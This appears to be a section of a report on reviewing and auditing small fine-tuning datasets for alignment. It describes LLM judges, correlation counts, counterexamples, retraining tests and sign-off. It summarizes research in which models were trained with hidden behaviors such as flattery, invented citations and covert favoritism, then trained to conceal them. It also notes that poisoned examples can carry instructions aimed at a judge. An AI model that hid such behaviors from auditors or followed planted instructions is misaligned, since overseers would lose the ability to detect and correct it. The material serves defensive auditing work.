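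People are good at finding errors that are visible in a single example. When Min and colleagues had people check 100 random preference labels, the checkers judged 13 of them wrong. People are much worse at predicting the side effects of training on a dataset. Machine-learning researchers who looked through small datasets scored 63%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. The two readings therefore protect well against bad content but poorly against content that looks harmless and has a bad effect.

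### Language models as additional readers

A language model can read 150,000 tokens in minutes, so a developer can have it review the set many times, checking each response for a different problem each time, such as factual errors or flattery of the user. Many current models can also process the whole set at once, which lets the developer ask broader questions, such as what a model might learn from these examples besides the intended behavior.

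Small sets make false alarms manageable. Suppose an LLM judge flags 90% of bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a set of 300 examples with five bad ones, it would flag about 19, of which four or five would be bad. A person could reread all 19 in an hour. In a million examples with five bad ones, the same judge would wrongly flag about 50,000.

Those rates are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones. Someone who isn't among the readers plants ten examples with known faults, and the developer counts how many each person and each model finds. The developer then has to remove the planted examples, and can easily check that they're gone using the fingerprints. The result depends on which faults are planted, since finding ten obvious ones doesn't show that a judge would find a subtle one.

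There is strong evidence that LLM judges work well when the problem is visible in the text. In Rosser and Lee's control experiment, the half of the data that the judge ranked highest contained 97% of the risky financial advice. Judges do less well on doubtful cases, such as Song and colleagues' suspicious pairs, which models disagreed about. Using models from several developers therefore helps, and a person should look at the disagreements. An attacker could also put instructions to the judge in a poisoned example, so a clean result from a model shouldn't replace the human readings.

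### Accidental correlations

The false-invention questions in Tülu 3's data were all reasonable examples by themselves. The problem was that the form of the question predicted a denial. A reviewer can look for such patterns by measuring how much more often a type of response R occurs when the prompt has some feature F:

D = P(R | F) − P(R | not F)

The counts should cover everything the model trains on, not only the set under review. Suppose the assistant admits that it doesn't know in all 300 of the set's examples, and 240 of them ask about a village. If the rest of the mix has only 60 questions about villages, and the assistant answers them all, then 240 of the 300 village questions in the whole mix get an admission, so P(R | F) is 80%. If admissions make up 1% of all the other examples, D is 79 percentage points. The model could learn to say it doesn't know about any village, including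 ones with well-documented histories. A reviewer who counted only within the set would miss this, because every response there is an admission and D is therefore zero.

A reviewer can find features worth counting by having a language model list ten attributes of each prompt and each response, as in Murray and colleagues' tracing method. The reviewer should add the writer, the length and the opening words to these lists, then start with the combinations that have a large D and occur in many examples.

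Statistical significance is a poor filter for patterns in a set this small. A significance test checks whether a pattern could have arisen by chance, but a coincidental pattern affects the trained model just as much as one that comes from a writer's habit. A pattern in only three examples may matter if no other training data covers the subject.

This search would probably have found the false-invention problem, because that problem shows up in simple counts. It can't find features that nobody lists, and it would fail completely on subliminal learning. In a few cases, Murray and colleagues retrained the model and found good evidence that such correlations cause behavior, but they give no success rate for the search.

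### Counterexamples

For each worrying correlation, the developer adds examples that share the feature but call for a different response. In the village case, these are questions about villages that the assistant can answer reliably. Adding 60 lowers the share of admissions among village questions from 80% to 67%, and adding 180 lowers it to 50%. The aim is to make the existence of a reliable answer a better guide to the correct response than the mention of a village, which doesn't require the share to fall to 1%.

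Nobody has a formula for how many counterexamples are enough, so the developer has to train with 20, 60 and 180 of them and compare the results. If each example takes ten minutes to write and two readers spend three minutes each on it, 60 examples take 16 hours of work.

The evidence for adding examples is better than the evidence for deleting them. Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's false denials by adding questions with true premises, and Conmy greatly reduced the denials his model had learned with 660 honest answers about China. By contrast, filtering out the examples that seemed to cause a behavior has often failed.

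Counterexamples need the same checks as the original examples because they can cause new problems. If they are all longer than the originals, the model may learn to respond to length, as appears to have happened in the financial-advice experiment by Rao and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues found that counterexamples can also make a hidden backdoor stronger.

### Retraining without one group at a time

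The next step is to test whether a group of examples is responsible for a behavior. The developer leaves out one author's or one topic's examples, trains again and measures the change. Three authors and seven topics make ten groups, which take 50 runs with five random seeds each. For comparison, the developer does another 50 runs that leave out equal numbers of random examples, and five runs on the whole set. That is 105 runs of up to 90 updates each. Testing every example individually with five seeds would take 1,500 runs.

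Such a test detects only fairly large effects. If each of the five models answers 100 test questions and shows the behavior about half the time, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for the combined rate and 3.2 points for the difference between two such rates. An effect then has to be about nine points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant, and larger still if results vary between seeds. Testing ten groups for 20 behaviors makes 200 comparisons, about ten of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so any striking result needs a second set of runs with new seeds.

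The groups can overlap in ways that hide the cause. If one author wrote all the examples about drug doses, the test can't separate the effect of the author's style from that of the subject. The developer could have someone else rewrite half of the dose examples and test again. If two authors share a habit, leaving out either author's examples may change nothing.

A behavior can also persist whichever group is removed, because almost any assistant-like examples would bring it out. To check for this, the developer should train one model on a version of the set that keeps one group's responses and replaces all the others with neutral ones, and another model on 300 unrelated examples.

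Retraining gives the strongest evidence of cause in the review, but only for behaviors that someone chose to measure. It also takes much more compute when the 300 examples are part of a larger mix. A developer could train on the rest of the mix once, save the weights, and train on each version of the small set from there. This shortcut changes the order of the data, which can affect the result, so it would be best for deciding which groups of examples to test with a full run.

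### Testing the trained model

Broad behavior tests look for problems that nobody predicted from the data. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran 2,600 automated sessions per model, in which another model probed the one being tested in about 1,300 scenarios. Auditors of a real model can't easily tell how much they missed, because nobody has a complete list of its faults.

To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with known hidden behaviors (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behavior from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either SFT on responses that reveal nothing or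 KTO, a method that also trains the model away from examples of confessing.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without access to the training data, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The audit succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behavior |
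|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from the testing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Making it continue many different openings of an assistant's response | 51.6% |
| Making it write many different user messages | 53.2% |
| Making it continue many different pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used another language model to generate a wide range of inputs. When the agent had to come up with its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

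Behaviors that appear in ordinary conversation were the easiest to find. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. When it also had Petri's summaries, it identified the tendency to agree more often, in 41 audits, but the concern for animals less often, in 37. Extra tools sometimes made results worse, partly because the agent spent its time following false leads.

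Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Audits succeeded least often on the kind of data in a small alignment set. Models trained on example conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and gone through SFT.

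These percentages don't transfer directly to a review of 300 examples. The hidden behaviors came from thousands of training items, so weaker effects from a smaller set could be harder to find. The models had also learned to conceal the behavior, whereas most accidental side effects would not be concealed. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. But ten guesses per audit is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely.

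One of their cases suggests a way to improve the tests. A model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it could make the model write user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The method was effective because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, a clue that came from the training prompts.

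A reviewer with the actual prompts wouldn't have to recover such clues and could start testing with those prompts, changing one feature at a time, such as the user's employer, the subject or the form of the question. Some tests should include the system prompt from training and others should omit it, since some learned traits appear only when it is there. Tests on unrelated subjects are still necessary because side effects appear there.

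Rare behaviors need many responses. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of its responses, the probability of seeing at least one case in m independent responses is

1 − (1 − r)^m

If a behavior appears in 1% of responses, a sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 0.1%, the sample needs to be about 3,000. Generating the responses takes little compute with a small model, so most of the effort goes into having people read the ones the judges flag.

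### Sign-off and versions

The review is only useful if the developer trains on the file that the reviewers approved. The last step is therefore to compute a fingerprint of the whole file, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and have the training software stop if the fingerprint doesn't match. This protects against accidental late edits and tampering by an insider. The person who signs off on the file can still make a bad decision, so that person shouldn't have written the examples, and a second person should approve any change.

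The approval should state the set's purpose, the problems reviewers found, how the developer resolved them and which objections remain, with the reasons for each. It should also list any useful ability the developer gave up, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8's business skills.

It should apply to one base model, one training method and one mix of other data. Changing any of these can change the effect of the same 300 examples, so the developer then has to repeat some of the steps. The table gives an invented history for the church-bell set.

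| Version | Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First 300 examples | All |
| 1.1 | Five responses rewritten and 60 counterexamples added | Origins and reading for those 65; every later step for the whole set |
| 1.1 in a new mix | None to the text | Search for copies and correlations, retraining, behavior tests |
| 1.2 | 12 examples deleted | Comparison with the list of situations to cover; correlations, retraining, behavior tests |

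Reading 65 examples takes each reader just over three hours, compared with 18 hours for all 360. The developer has to keep the old versions, because a problem may appear only after release and tracing it will require the exact data.

No experiment has tested whether sign-off makes models safer. The argument for it comes from software development, where teams routinely record every change and have a colleague approve it.

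A developer can also have a person or another model check the review itself. Before publishing its assessment of Opus 5's alignment, Anthropic gave a near-final draft to another model, Claude Mythos 5, along with access to many of the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and judged that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later took them back. Anthropic revised the text in response. A similar check on the review of a small dataset could catch concerns that readers raised but the final record omitted, although a model from the same company isn't an independent auditor.
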